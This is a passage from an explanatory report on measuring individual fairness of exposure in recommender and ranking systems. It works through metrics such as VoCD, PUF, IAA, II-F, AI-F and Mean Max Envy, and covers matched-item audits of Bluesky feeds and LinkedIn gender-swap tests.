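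VoCD also uses plain counts, so B and D have equal exposure under it. With logarithmic weights, their exposures are 1.00 and 0.63, and the disparity of 0.37 exceeds the tolerance by 0.17. Replacing the counts with weighted exposure corrects this error without changing the rest of the formula.

### Two methods for meeting the standard

Wang and Wang used VoCD to make recommenders fairer during training, not to evaluate finished lists. Their first method, embedding-based re-ranking, adds (α, β)-fairness as a constraint to the recommender's training objective. The recommender learns to predict what users want while limiting violations between similar items. The size of the current violation affects how strongly training enforces fairness.

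Their second method, greedy substitution, replaces items that have many displays with items that have few in the finished lists. In the five-item feed, it could replace A with E in the lists of u1 and u2. The event reports would then have two, one and two displays, and VoCD with E included would fall from 0.72 to 0.20. This method requires no retraining, so a platform could apply it to a recommender it can't modify. The training method can instead adjust all the predictions together.

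Wang and Wang tested greedy substitution and embedding-based re-ranking on two real-world datasets with several deep recommenders. Both methods beat the main alternatives at the time on fairness and accuracy. Those alternatives guaranteed every item a minimum number of displays, whether or not the items were similar. Embedding-based re-ranking balanced fairness and accuracy best, ahead of greedy substitution and a combination of the two methods.

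Researchers still use greedy substitution. In an October 2026 study, Rampisela and colleagues applied a modified version that replaces up to 25% of recommendations, swapping the most popular items for the least popular. They set β to 0.05, which is strict for rarely displayed items because two items with fewer than 20 displays each would need exactly equal counts.

### Keeping a ranking stable

An earlier paper, *Individually Fair Ranking* (Bower, Eftekhari and colleagues, 2021), applied the Lipschitz idea to whole rankings. It starts from a hypothetical change to the candidates. For example, an employer ranks ten job applicants, then ranks the same ten with every applicant's gender changed. If gender is irrelevant to the job, the order should stay the same.

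Their training method, SenSTIR, requires a distance between items that ignores such irrelevant differences. It uses this to measure the distance between two sets of items by optimal transport, which matches the items in one set with those in the other so that the average distance between matched items is as small as possible. During training, SenSTIR searches for a set that is close to the real one but that the model scores very differently, and penalises the model for the difference in scores.

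Bower and colleagues first tested SenSTIR on artificial data in which each item's relevance was the sum of two features. For items from a minority group, the data wrongly recorded the second feature as 0. Ordinary training gave very different scores to a majority item and a minority item that were almost equally relevant. With a strong enough penalty, SenSTIR scored them nearly the same.

Another test used credit records for 1,000 people, arranged in groups of ten, and measured how much the ranking changed when everyone's recorded gender was switched. SenSTIR could make the ranking completely stable while keeping its relevance relatively high. The distance in this test ignored differences linked to age, so the stability extended to gender even though the method had not been set to ignore it. On the artificial data, a competing method designed to share exposure fairly between groups produced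 less stable rankings than ordinary training did.

The method depends on how accurately its distance measures the similarity between items. Bower and colleagues proved a bound showing that a model with a small penalty on its training data will also tend to have a small penalty on new data. But the bound includes a term for errors in the distance, and that term does not shrink as the training data grow.

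A stable ranking can still give similar items unequal exposure. Suppose two applicants have scores of 1.00 and 0.99. A system that sorts by score always puts the first applicant on top, so with logarithmic weights their exposures are 1.00 and 0.63. Changing everyone's gender might not change this order, in which case the ranking would pass the stability test.

Bower and colleagues train a model that draws rankings at random, with higher-scoring items more likely to come first. Under their formula, the first applicant would rank above the second about 50.25% of the time, and their average exposures would be almost equal. Similar scores lead to similar exposure only if the method for turning scores into rankings preserves the similarity.

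### Weighting pairs by similarity

A more recent measure for users shows how to avoid the thresholds α and β. Rampisela and colleagues designed Pairwise User unFairness (PUF) to check whether similar users get equally good recommendations. It includes every pair of users and gives more weight to the pairs that are more alike:

PUF = average over all pairs of sim(u, v) × |S(u) − S(v)|.

Here sim(u, v) is the similarity between two users, from 0 to 1, and S is the quality of a user's recommendations, such as the share of the top ten that the user found relevant. If two users have a similarity of 0.9 and shares of 0.5 and 0.3, the pair contributes 0.18. Two users with a similarity of 0.1 and shares of 0.9 and 0.1 contribute only 0.08, despite the much larger gap. The printed formula counts each pair twice but divides by the number of distinct pairs, so it gives double the average contribution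 per pair.

Some earlier measures of individual fairness for users compared recommendation quality without considering whether the users were similar. Another checked whether similar users received similar items, but not whether those users liked the items.

PUF still depends on the choice of similarity measure. Rampisela and colleagues tested it with seven recommenders on four datasets, comparing users' past choices with both cosine similarity and the Jaccard index. On MovieLens-20M, switching from cosine to Jaccard reduced MultiVAE's score from 0.050 to 0.030, but MultiVAE remained the fairest of the seven. The order of the recommenders may therefore be more reliable than their scores. On a dataset of short videos, the scores based on the share of relevant items were all 0.0001 or less after rounding, too small to separate the recommenders.

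PUF also tends to favour poor recommenders. On three of the four datasets, systems with more relevant recommendations almost always had less fair PUF scores, and the tendency was weaker on Lastfm. A system that recommends nothing of interest to anyone gets a fair score because its quality is equally low for every user. Comparing exposure between items has the same problem, since reports A, B and E would have equal exposure if the five-item feed never displayed any of them.

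As an illustration, the same approach can be adapted to items. No published study has tested the following formula. Let e be an item's position-weighted exposure, divided by the exposure it would have if it were first on every user's list:

pairwise item unfairness = Σ sim(i, j) × |eᵢ − eⱼ| / Σ sim(i, j).

Both sums cover all pairs of items, including those nobody saw. Dividing by the total similarity keeps the score from shrinking just because most pairs are dissimilar. The gap |eᵢ − eⱼ| also uses the same scale for every pair, which avoids VoCD's problem with counts of 0 and 1.

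Suppose the three event reports have a similarity of 0.9 with one another, and every other pair has a similarity of 0.1. With logarithmic weights, the values of e in the original feed are 0.91 for A, 0.25 for B, 0.32 for C, 0.16 for D and 0 for E. The table compares this feed with the one in which C takes B's slot, and with the rearranged feed, assuming that C is in second place on each list there. Lower scores are fairer throughout:

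| Feed | VoCD, displayed items | VoCD, all items | Pairwise item unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| C replaces B | no pairs | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Rearranged | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

The new score rises slightly when B loses its only display, while VoCD for all items falls. The new score still depends on the representation. If B and D were the only pair with a similarity of 0.9, the original feed would score 0.26, half its previous value. This is a smaller change than VoCD's fall from 0.55 to 0.

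Removing the threshold causes a new problem in a large catalogue. Suppose Lastfm's 2,823 items formed 941 groups of three, with the same similarities of 0.9 within groups and 0.1 between them. There would be 2,823 similar pairs and almost four million dissimilar ones. Even at a weight of 0.1 each, the dissimilar pairs would make up more than 99% of the total weight, so the score would mostly measure equality across the whole catalogue. To avoid this, the weights would have to fall to almost 0 for dissimilar items, and deciding how quickly they fall is much like choosing α.

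## Measuring exposure against relevance over repeated rankings

Another way to decide which items are similar is to use the platform's existing predictions of how relevant each item is to each user, and count two items as similar if they suit the user equally well. This requires no embedding or labels, but a single ranking can't give two such items equal exposure. Suppose a system scores one item 0.50 and another 0.49 and always ranks them first and second. With logarithmic weights, the first item gets an exposure of 1.00 and the second gets 0.63, so a 2% gap in relevance produces a 37% gap in exposure. If the system alternates their order, each item gets an average exposure of 0.82.

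Diaz, Mitra and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure*, point out that any fixed ranking gives equally relevant items unequal exposure, because exposure falls with position and two items can't share a position. An auditor therefore has to judge equality over many rankings, or from the probability that the system produces each possible ranking.

### Alternating and randomised rankings

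Amortised exposure is the total exposure an item receives over a sequence of rankings. A system can keep two items' totals close by recording them and moving an item up when it falls behind. Expected exposure is an item's average exposure over all the rankings the system might draw, weighted by their probabilities. If the system tosses a coin to order the two items, each has an expected exposure of 0.82, even for a user who sees only one list.

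Actual exposure can still differ by chance. After ten coin tosses, the gap between the two items' totals has a standard deviation of about 14% of their average total. The figure falls to 4.5% after 100 tosses and to less than 0.5% after 10,000. An auditor who has collected only a few lists may therefore find a gap between two items that the system treats identically.

*Exposure-Based Reinforcement Learning to Rank* (Oosterhuis, Jagerman and colleagues, 2026) describes the Plackett-Luce model, the usual way to randomise longer lists. The model fills the list from the top, choosing each item from those not yet placed with probability proportional to e^score. Adding random Gumbel noise to every score and then sorting quickly produces rankings with the same probabilities.

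Two items with almost equal scores each come first about half the time, as in Bower and colleagues' random rankings. But if the system multiplies scores of 0.50 and 0.49 by 100 before ranking the items, the first item comes first 73% of the time, and the expected exposures are 0.90 and 0.73. If it multiplies them by 1,000, the first item almost always comes first. A randomised feed can therefore be nearly as unequal as a fixed one, depending on how the system scales its scores.

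### Exposure in proportion to relevance

In 2018, two groups of researchers proposed that exposure should be proportional to relevance. Singh and Joachims applied the idea mainly to groups of items, and Biega and colleagues applied it to individual items over a sequence of rankings. For any two items, the exposure-to-merit ratio should be the same:

exposure(i) / relevance(i) = exposure(j) / relevance(j).

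In the fixed order, the two items have exposure-to-relevance ratios of 2.00 and 1.29. Alternating the order gives 1.63 and 1.66, which slightly favours the less relevant item. The ratios are equal if the first item is on top 52% of the time. Equal exposure for equal relevance is a special case of requiring equal ratios, which also determines how much more exposure a more relevant item should get.

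To score a whole ranking system, researchers often average the squared difference between the ratios over all pairs of items. The fixed order scores 0.51 and the alternating one 0.001. This fails when an item has no relevance, because the ratio then divides by zero. Oosterhuis and colleagues also give a version without division:

unfairness = average over pairs of (exposure(i) × relevance(j) − exposure(j) × relevance(i))².

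This version penalises a system for exposing an irrelevant item when there is a relevant item to compare it with. Two irrelevant items add nothing to the score, however unequal their exposure.

Biega and colleagues' own measure is Inequity of Amortized Attention (IAA). Rampisela gives a version that later researchers adapted for recommender systems:

IAA = average over users and items of |average exposure − average relevance|.

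The averages inside the bars cover the successive rankings a user receives, and both quantities range from 0 to 1. Each user's most relevant item has a relevance of 1, and the least relevant has a relevance of 0.

This scaling can hide the difference between a fixed and an alternating order. Suppose the catalogue contains a third item, which is irrelevant and never appears. The three relevances become 1.00, 0.98 and 0. If the first slot is worth 1 and the second 0.5, the fixed order leaves the first item with no shortfall and the second with 0.48. Alternating leaves shortfalls of 0.25 and 0.23. The average shortfall over the three items is 0.16 in both cases, so the two systems are equally fair by IAA. The averages match because neither item gets more exposure than its relevance, so moving exposure between them lowers one shortfall by as much as it raises the other.

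Converting exposure and relevance to shares of their totals solves this. The fixed order then scores 0.11 and the alternating one 0.003.

### Equal expected exposure

Diaz and colleagues propose a principle of equal expected exposure instead of proportionality. Under this principle, items of the same relevance to a given user's need should get the same expected exposure, and more relevant items should still come first.

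They derive a target from an imaginary system that knows which items are relevant. It puts all the relevant items above the irrelevant ones and shuffles each set at random. If there are m relevant items and users look at positions according to the geometric function with patience γ, the target exposure of each relevant item is:

target = (1 + γ + … + γ^(m − 1)) / m = (1 − γ^m) / (m × (1 − γ)).

With two relevant items and γ = 0.8, the target exposure for each is 0.9. In a large catalogue, the target for an irrelevant item is close to 0.

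The measure adds up the squared differences between each item's expected exposure and its target. Diaz and colleagues split this sum into three parts:

error = Σ exposure² − 2 × Σ (exposure × target) + Σ target².

The first part measures how concentrated the exposure is, and the second measures how much of it goes to relevant items. The third is constant for a given need. With two relevant items, a fixed order gives 1.64 − 3.24 + 1.62 = 0.02, and alternating their order gives 1.62 − 3.24 + 1.62 = 0. Alternating reduces concentration without taking exposure away from relevant items. Shuffling the whole catalogue would make exposure even less concentrated, but most of it would go to irrelevant items.

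Wu and colleagues adapted the measure for recommender systems in two forms. They resemble II-D and AI-D but compare exposure with the target instead of with random exposure:

II-F = average over user–item pairs of (expected exposure − target)²

AI-F = average over items of (expected exposure averaged over users − target averaged over users)².

Individual-user-to-individual-item fairness (II-F) is measured separately for each user. With all-users-to-individual-item fairness (AI-F), one user's lists can offset another's. Suppose two items are both relevant to two users, and the system always ranks the first item on top for one user and the second item on top for the other. AI-F is a perfect 0, but II-F is 0.01 because neither user's order ever changes.

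Rampisela worked through every possible outcome for two users with two slots each and a catalogue of three items. The lowest possible II-F was 0.007 with one list per user, 0 with two and 0.0007 with three. Over two lists, two equally relevant items can each rank first once, but over three lists they can't split the first places evenly.

Averaging over users can also hide a serious failure. Suppose a gardening video suits only the first of two users and a chess video suits only the second. Each user has one slot, and the system shows each the wrong video. Each video gets the average exposure it should, so AI-F is 0, but II-F is 1, the worst possible score. Diaz and colleagues similarly object to adding up exposure across different needs, because the system can give an item the right total by showing it for needs it doesn't meet.

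II-F therefore seems better when a system can vary each user's lists. AI-F may be more practical when each user receives only one list, as long as an auditor also checks whether the lists suit the users.

If relevance has several grades, the ideal system sorts items by grade and shuffles them only within a grade. If 0.50 and 0.49 count as different grades, the target is again a fixed order that gives nearly equal items unequal exposure. Somebody therefore has to choose how wide a grade should be, much as they have to choose the similarity threshold α.

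### Comparing an item's benefit with chance

Joachims later criticised the proportional standard. Saito and Joachims (2022), in *Fair Ranking as Fair Division*, argue that items need exposure to interested users, not just exposure. They measure an item's impact as:

impact = sum over users of (expected exposure to the user × relevance to the user).

Their example has two users and two items, and only the top position counts. The first item has a relevance of 0.8 to user 1 and 0.5 to user 2. The second has 0.3 and 0.4. The totals are 1.3 and 0.7, so proportionality requires exposures in the same amounts. One way to achieve this is to rank the first item at the top every time for user 1 and 30% of the time for user 2, with the second item at the top otherwise.

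The second item then has an impact of 0.7 × 0.4, or 0.28. This is less than the 0.35 it would get from a random order, even though its exposure is exactly proportional to its relevance.

Saito and Joachims propose two standards that avoid this. Every item should do at least as well as under random ranking, and no item should do better with another item's slots than with its own. Three scores measure how far a system meets them:

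- Item Better-Off (IBO) is the percentage of items with at least 1.1 times their impact under random ranking.
- Item Worse-Off (IWO) is the percentage with at most 0.9 times that impact.
- Mean Max Envy (MME) is the average, over items, of the most impact an item could gain by taking another item's slots.

In the example, four ways of filling the top places give these results:

| Top places | Impact of item 1 | Impact of item 2 | Better off | Worse off | Mean Max Envy |
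|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always item 1 | 1.30 | 0.00 | 50% | 50% | 0.35 |
| Proportional exposure | 0.95 | 0.28 | 50% | 50% | 0.07 |
| Random | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0% | 0% | 0.00 |
| Item 1 for user 1, item 2 for user 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 100% | 0% | 0.00 |

The last row has the largest possible product of the two impacts. Saito and Joachims recommend maximising this product, which economists call Nash social welfare, because a ranking that gives any item almost no impact scores badly. In this example, the method gives each item the user with whom it does best, and both items get equal exposure although the first has almost twice the total relevance.

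The measures make different demands on a ranking system:

| Measure | If two items are equally relevant to every user | If one is twice as relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure-to-merit ratio | Equal exposure | Twice the exposure |
| IAA, using shares | Equal exposure | Twice the exposure |
| II-F | Equal exposure to each user | More exposure, set by the value of the slots |
| AI-F | Equal exposure on average | More exposure on average, set by the value of the slots |
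| Better-off and worse-off scores | No comparison between them | No comparison between them |
| Mean Max Envy | Equal impact | No fixed ratio |

The better-off and worse-off scores don't ensure equal treatment on their own. If one item gets twice its random impact and an equally relevant one gets 20 times as much, both count as better off.

### Tests on four datasets

Rampisela and colleagues tested these measures in 2024, and Rampisela's thesis includes a more detailed follow-up from 2025. They used datasets on music, beauty products, short videos and films, with between 1,054 and 49,378 users each. Four recommenders each produced a list of ten items per user. The researchers also made a second version of each recommender's lists that promoted less-exposed items from its top 25, giving eight sets of lists per dataset. They also tested a pairwise disparity measure, which either divides each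 item's exposure by its relevance or multiplies the two, then compares the results between items.

The tests used yes-or-no relevance labels and gave each user only one list. They therefore provide good evidence about how the formulas handle ordinary offline data, but little about how they behave over repeated rankings, which most of the formulas were designed for.

The original better-off and worse-off formulas produced no result for any of the 32 sets of lists. They divide by an item's impact under random ranking, which is 0 if no test user finds the item relevant. Rampisela and colleagues solved this by leaving out those items. The usual version of IAA also fails when each user has only one slot, because its slot weights divide by k − 1, which is then 0.

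Several other measures gave scores too small to interpret. On the film data, II-F rounded to 0.000 for all eight sets of lists, which suggests almost perfect fairness, while the worse-off score for the same lists was between 91% and 99%. When Rampisela rescaled II-F between the best and worst scores possible for each user, it ranged from 0.83 to 0.91. This correction works only for single lists with yes-or-no labels.

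An artificial test showed that some scores barely respond to large changes in recommendations. The researchers reran the replacement test from the 2023 review, in which 1,000 users start with the same ten items and each end with ten that nobody else receives. This time, the shared items suited only one user, while each replacement suited the user who received it. The better-off and worse-off scores moved across their whole range, but the original versions of IAA, II-F, AI-F, Mean Max Envy and the multiplied disparity stayed between 0 and 0.0015.

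II-F is small because it averages over the whole catalogue. Only the ten items a user receives and the ten relevant to them can add to the score, and each adds at most 1, so the average over 10,000 items can't exceed 0.002.

The measures also disagreed about which lists were fairer. The table shows what happened on the music data when the researchers promoted less-exposed items in the lists from NCL, a recommender based on a neural network:

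| Measure | Better when | Original lists | After promotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDCG (relevance) | higher | 0.261 | 0.115 |
| Gini (exposure only) | lower | 0.872 | 0.728 |
| II-F, rescaled | lower | 0.739 | 0.890 |
| IAA, rescaled | lower | 0.749 | 0.894 |
| Multiplied disparity, rescaled | lower | 0.290 | 0.122 |
| Better-off score | higher | 0.242 | 0.292 |

The change made the lists less fair according to II-F and IAA but fairer according to the other two relevance-aware measures. II-F and IAA mostly followed the relevance scores on all four datasets, while AI-F and Mean Max Envy mostly followed the exposure-only measures. II-F and AI-F share the same target, yet on the short-video data they ranked only 5 of the 28 pairs of lists in the same order. Rampisela and colleagues concluded that none of the measures reliably accounts for both relevance and fairness.

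With ten slots and 2,823 artists, a random list has about a 0.35% chance of including a given artist, so one appearance before an interested user was enough to put all but the most popular artists above the better-off score's threshold. The score of 0.292 therefore means roughly that 29% of the artists with any interested test user reached at least one of them. That is useful to know about a feed, but we can learn little from it about whether similar artists got similar exposure.

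Missing labels also affect the scores, because a dataset records only some of the items each user would like. In one of Rampisela's examples, a user receives two relevant items from a catalogue of five, and the relevance of the other three is unknown. IAA is 0.2 if they are irrelevant and 0.8 if they are relevant. In the experiments, labelling extra items below the top ten as relevant made the rankings appear less fair on IAA, the rescaled II-F and the worse-off score, but fairer on the divided disparity. Scores were most stable on the film data, where the median user had 46 relevant items, compared with eight or fewer in the other datasets.

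Rampisela recommends the rescaled multiplied disparity as one of the better choices, with the better-off and worse-off scores as alternatives. The multiplied disparity compares exposure multiplied by relevance across items. When a list contains nothing relevant, this product is 0 for every item, so the list gets the fairest score. The measure therefore makes sense only alongside a separate relevance score.

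Rampisela and colleagues were more critical in 2026, calling measures that combine fairness and relevance ad hoc, unstable and often imbalanced. They now prefer to measure the two separately and compare the results with the best attainable combinations.

### When relevance is uncertain

All these measures treat relevance as known, but a live platform has only predictions of it. Predictions can replace the missing labels, but as Rampisela notes, the fairness score then depends on how well the model predicts relevance, and scores based on different models aren't comparable.

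A system can also pass a test that relies on its own mistaken relevance estimates. Suppose two posts are equally relevant, but the system has rarely shown the second. It has therefore collected few clicks on that post and predicts that it is half as relevant as the first. If the system then gives it half the exposure, both posts have the same exposure-to-merit ratio, and the system passes. The post's low exposure in the past is used to justify low exposure now, as can happen with embeddings trained on clicks.

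An auditor can avoid this circularity by collecting relevance judgements from people who don't know how the system ranked the items. A platform can correct its click data for position bias, but this doesn't help an item that nobody has seen. Randomised ranking gives such items some displays. Diaz and colleagues note that researchers originally randomised rankings partly to gather better feedback, so the same displays can both spread exposure and provide feedback on relevance.

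A system can also account for the uncertainty when it ranks. Suppose its estimates of 0.50 and 0.49 each have a standard error of 0.05. The first item has about a 56% chance of being the more relevant one. If the system puts it on top 56% of the time, the exposures are 0.84 and 0.79. This seems fairer than a fixed order, since the evidence barely favours the first item.

With more data, the standard errors might fall to 0.005. The first item would then have a 92% chance of being more relevant, and the exposures would be 0.97 and 0.66. Uncertainty justifies treating the two items alike only while it lasts. Anyone who thinks a real difference of 0.01 is too small to justify this gap in exposure needs a separate argument for equal exposure.

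Saito and Joachims found that their method kept envy close to zero even when relevance predictions were noisy. That is encouraging when errors are random, but errors caused by past exposure consistently favour items users have already seen.

### Why proportional?

Saito and Joachims also object that nobody has justified a linear link between relevance and exposure. If two items have relevances of 0.8 and 0.4, a linear rule gives the first twice as much exposure. A rule based on squared relevance gives it four times as much, and one based on square roots gives it about 1.4 times as much. All three rules give equally relevant items equal exposure, so that requirement is no basis for choosing between them.

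Proportional exposure also depends on the scale of the scores. Items scored 0.50 and 0.49 get nearly equal exposure, but an item with a 2% chance of a click gets twice the exposure of one with a 1% chance, although the gap is 0.01 in both cases. Subtracting 0.48 from the first two scores would keep their order but turn them into 0.02 and 0.01, so the first item would get twice the exposure of the second. Proportionality is therefore only appropriate for scores with a meaningful zero, such as click probabilities, and many ranking scores don't have one.

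Supporters of proportionality could reply that a platform has to choose some rule, and that a linear one is simple and public. It is also easy to interpret when relevance is a click probability, because an item expected to get twice as many clicks per view gets twice as many views. The policy is reasonable, but a provider who would do better under a square-root rule has no obvious reason to accept it.

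Equal expected exposure doesn't require choosing a curve, but it does require grades. Saito and Joachims propose standards that require neither, although calculating impact still requires relevance scores. For a report mainly about similar items, equal exposure within narrow grades seems safest because it assumes the least about how much more exposure a better item deserves.

### Envy in personalised lists

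Mean Max Envy is based on how much an item would gain by taking over all of another item's slots. This works well when many users see much the same list, but it can miss neglect in a highly personalised feed. Suppose 1,000 people would like a report on a rare disease, but each has only one slot, and the system shows each person a different item and never the report. If the report took over any other item's slots, it would reach only one of the 1,000, so its measured loss is one reader.

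The comparison with random ranking detects this case. If the catalogue has 10,000 items, a random choice would reach 0.1 interested readers on average, and the report reaches none, so it counts as worse off. But reaching a single reader would make it count as better off, even with the other 999 unreached. In personalised feeds, II-F is more direct because it compares a target with the report's exposure to each interested person.

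Saito and Joachims could reply that envy is meant to test whether the system has favoured one item over another, not to measure how much an item has lost. In this example, the readers the report lost did not all go to a single item. An auditor who wants to find neglected items therefore needs a different measure.

### Providers who want different things

Tu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Equity vs. Equality*, object to giving similar providers equal exposure in the first place. An established brand may care mostly about sales, while a new one may want people to see its name. Tu and colleagues let each provider assign one value to a view and another to a sale. A provider's gain is:

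gain = sum over displays of exposure × (value of a view + relevance × value of a sale).

Relevance here is the chance that someone who sees an item buys it. The system should make each provider's gain proportional to an expected gain set in advance. If every provider values a view at 1 and a sale at 0, and the expected gain is the provider's average relevance, this requirement becomes the exposure-to-merit rule. Gain covers more than income, because a provider can value being seen even when no sale follows.

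In simulations on recommendation datasets, a ranking method built on this standard achieved better trade-offs between relevance and fairness than existing methods. The simulations assumed that each provider's preferences were already available to the system.

Providers might have a reason to misstate how much they value exposure. Suppose a new brand values each view at 1, whether or not it leads to a sale, and an established brand values only sales, at 2 each. If one viewer in five buys, each unit of exposure is worth 1 to the new brand and 0.4 to the established one. Dividing 200 units so that both have the same expected gain gives the new brand 57 and the established one 143. By claiming that a view is worth only 0.5, the new brand could raise its share to 89. Tu and colleagues suggest estimating the values from prices, production costs or the fees providers are willing to pay for promotion.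 Prices and costs would be harder to manipulate than a provider's own statement, but they are weak evidence of how much a new brand values being seen.

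## Testing live feeds with identical or matched items

An auditor outside a platform rarely knows the relevance scores behind a ranking or what each provider hopes to gain from it, but can run a matched-item audit without either. The auditor finds or creates a matched set, which is a group of identical or near-identical items that competed for the same list at the same time, and compares their exposure. Twitter's logs showed that a few authors got most of the impressions, but not how much of this was due to what they posted and how much to who they were. By comparing identical posts from different people, an auditor can rule out content as the reason one ranks far higher.

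Wang and Singhal (2026), in *Whose Posts Get Ranked*, trace the method to tests of hiring. For a study published in 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers identical résumés under different names, so differences in experience or education could not explain any difference in the replies.

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) found that the same songs could have very different success in artificial music markets. Identical items can therefore differ widely in success even when no one favours a particular provider, for instance because one item became popular early. Lakkaraju, McAuley and Leskovec (2013) studied images posted repeatedly on Reddit and found that an image's success depended on its title and when it was posted. An auditor who matches only the image could mistake the effect of a good title for favouritism.

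### Identical posts on Bluesky

Bluesky is a social network where anyone can publish a custom feed, an independently run ranking that other users can subscribe to. It has roughly 40,000 of these feeds from 18,000 creators. Wang and Singhal recorded the top 50 posts of public feeds about every ten minutes from February to April 2026. They kept only the snapshots that had 50 different posts in 50 different positions, which left 297,093 snapshots of 1,366 feeds.

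They then looked for posts by different authors whose text matched byte for byte. All copies had to have been posted within the seven days before the snapshot and within two hours of each other. They found 64,853 matched sets in 250 feeds. Most consisted of news and sports headlines, fan hashtags and greetings, often from paired accounts that publish the same text. No single text made up more than 0.5% of the sets, though one feed supplied 11% of them.

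As their main measure of exposure, Wang and Singhal used the 1/rank weight, with the logarithmic weight as an alternative. A copy missing from the list got zero. They found large gaps:

- In 33% of the sets, one copy was on the list and another was not.
- In 6.8%, one copy was in the top ten and another was not on the list at all.
- Among sets with exactly two copies, at least one of them listed, the better-placed copy had 66% of the pair's exposure on average.

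The 33% is weaker evidence than the 6.8% because it includes some near misses, such as when one copy ranked 50th and was listed while the other would have ranked 51st and was not.

For the same pairs, the average gap in logarithmic weight was 0.102, about the difference between 10th and 40th place. Much of this gap comes from copies that did not appear in the list. The logarithmic weight of 50th place is still 0.18, so a post that drops off the bottom loses at least that much. Under 1/rank, a post that drops from 50th place loses only 0.02. In the most unequal tenth of the sets, the logarithmic gap reached 0.25, the full weight of 15th place. When Wang and Singhal required the copies to be within 30 minutes of each other instead of two hours, the average gap fell by only a sixth, to 0.085, so differences in age explain little of it.

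The audit probably misses the worst-treated posts. Wang and Singhal collected posts from the lists themselves, so they could not find a duplicate that never appeared in any list they recorded.

### New authors and known ones

An author's history on the feed predicted which copy would do better. Wang and Singhal classed an author as new if the feed had not listed any of that author's posts earlier in their records. For the same text, new authors got 0.061 less 1/rank weight than other authors. The average slot in a list of 50 has a weight of 0.09, so the gap is about two-thirds of an average slot's weight. With the 30-minute limit, new authors were also 27 percentage points less likely to make the list.

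In 6,768 sets, a new author competed with one the feed had listed before, and the new author's copy ranked higher in only 16% of them. Having more followers didn't help much, since the new author's copy still ranked lower in 74% of the 746 sets where the new author had the larger following. These head-to-head results are useful because they don't depend on a weighting curve, as the average penalty does. Under 1/rank weighting, first and second place differ by 0.5, so a few sets near the top of a list can strongly affect the average.

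Greater past exposure on the feed was also associated with greater current exposure, by about 0.02 for each doubling of past exposure. This result is less certain because it missed the usual 5% threshold for false discoveries after a correction for multiple tests across all the features that Wang and Singhal tested.

The new-author penalty held up better. It stayed negative when the researchers left out any one of the 250 feeds, and barely changed when they left out the author who had posted the most duplicates. They also considered whether the feeds were hiding repeats. A feed can reasonably list the first copy and drop later ones, and if known authors tend to post first, new authors would lose for that reason alone. Adjusting for the order in which the copies arrived reduced the penalty to 0.049 but did not remove it.

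### What fixed effects remove

Wang and Singhal estimated the penalty with a regression that includes matched-set fixed effects. In practice, this means comparing each copy only with the other copies in its own set. Four invented sets show why this matters:

| Text | Known author | New author | New minus known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football score | 4th (0.25) | 10th (0.10) | −0.15 |
| Weather warning | 20th (0.05) | not listed (0) | −0.05 |
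| Morning greeting | 10th (0.10) | 5th (0.20) | +0.10 |
| Fan hashtag | none | 1st (1.00) and 2nd (0.50) | no comparison |

New authors have a simple average weight of 0.36 and known authors 0.13, but the fan hashtag alone accounts for this gap, perhaps because it appeared on a quiet feed with little competition. The first three sets, which each compared a new author with a known one, give an average difference of −0.03. The fourth set is excluded because both of its authors are new.

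Fixed effects remove the influence of everything the copies in a set share, including the feed, the moment, the text, its subject and how much other material was competing for a place in the list. The auditor doesn't have to measure these things or even know what they are. But much of the data then contributes nothing to the estimate. The estimate of the penalty depends mainly on the sets that include both new and known authors, which make up about a tenth of the 64,853 sets. The same two posts can also appear in many snapshots, which makes the sample look larger than it is. Wang and Singhal allowed for this by treating all sets with the same text as related when they calculated the margin of error.

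Two posts with the same text may still differ in their attached pictures, place in a conversation or moderation labels. Wang and Singhal tested 304 such features, including whether a post had an image or was a reply, and found no detectable link between any of them and exposure. Attachments are therefore an unlikely explanation for differences in exposure, although testing only for the presence of an image would miss differences in picture quality.

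The authors differ too, and this is a more serious problem because most of the feeds don't disclose how they work. Suppose a feed accepts posts only from a list of 200 approved accounts. Soon only those accounts would have a history there. The data would show a heavy penalty for new authors, even though the feed doesn't use past exposure to select posts. In a feed that ranks by likes, known authors might rank higher because their followers respond faster. The study shows that newcomers do worse with the same text, but it can't show that being new is the cause.

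The records also begin only in February 2026, so an author whom a feed listed every day in January but did not list again until March would count as new. If such authors still have some advantage, counting them with real newcomers makes the measured penalty too small.

Finally, the comparison only covers exposure within each feed. Suppose one author is well known on a football feed and another on a local news feed, and both post the same match score. Each may get more exposure than the other on one feed and less on the other feed, so that their total exposure is about equal. Wang and Singhal describe their results as early evidence that having many independent feeds is not enough to give identical texts equal exposure. This holds within a feed, but testing it for Bluesky as a whole would require adding up each post's exposure across feeds, weighted by how many people use each feed.

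### Is it unfair to favour a known author?

A feed's creator can give several reasons for preferring a familiar author. An author with a record of accurate reporting is easier to trust than a newcomer who posts the same headline. Many duplicates are spam, and new accounts are more likely to be spammers. Some custom feeds may also be more like a club newsletter than a public service, and their subscribers may have joined to hear from particular people.

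One argument against favouring established authors is that the text is identical, so the newcomer's post is no worse to read. An author's history on a feed is also largely a result of the feed's earlier rankings. A newcomer who is ranked lower five times out of six has few chances to build the history needed to rank higher later. Wang and Singhal compare this pattern to the popularity feedback loops of centralised recommenders.

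A feed's use of an author's history seems legitimate if that history shows that readers liked the author's posts more often than other posts in similar positions, since this is evidence about the author. How often the feed has displayed the author is evidence about the feed instead. Wang and Singhal measured only this display history, because ranked lists do not record how readers reacted. A feed's operator could separate the two by placing a small random share of new authors' posts higher up and comparing readers' reactions to them with reactions to established authors' posts. If readers responded equally well to both, the operator would have little reason to keep ranking new authors lower.

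The size of the preference also matters. A feed might reasonably use a record of good posts to choose between two identical headlines, but that doesn't mean it should favor the poster with the better record nearly every time. A split of 84 to 16 seems hard to defend in a feed open to everyone, unless most of the newcomers were spammers. In a feed with a fixed list of contributors, the same split might only reflect a policy that subscribers know about and like.

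### Changing gender on LinkedIn

In late 2025, LinkedIn users ran their own tests of whether the site favours men. The Independent traces the trend to a test by two entrepreneurs, Cindy Gallop and Jane Evans. They and two men they recruited, Matt Lawton and Stephen McGinnis, published identical posts at the same time. The women had more than 154,000 followers between them and the men about 9,400, yet the men's posts had much higher reach and engagement.

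Gallop had reason to suspect that the ranking had changed. That August, according to Business Report (2025), a LinkedIn vice-president wrote that the company had begun using large language models in the systems that classify and distribute posts. Gallop saw a sudden drop in reach, repeatedly asked the company whether the algorithm was responsible, and was dissatisfied with the answers.

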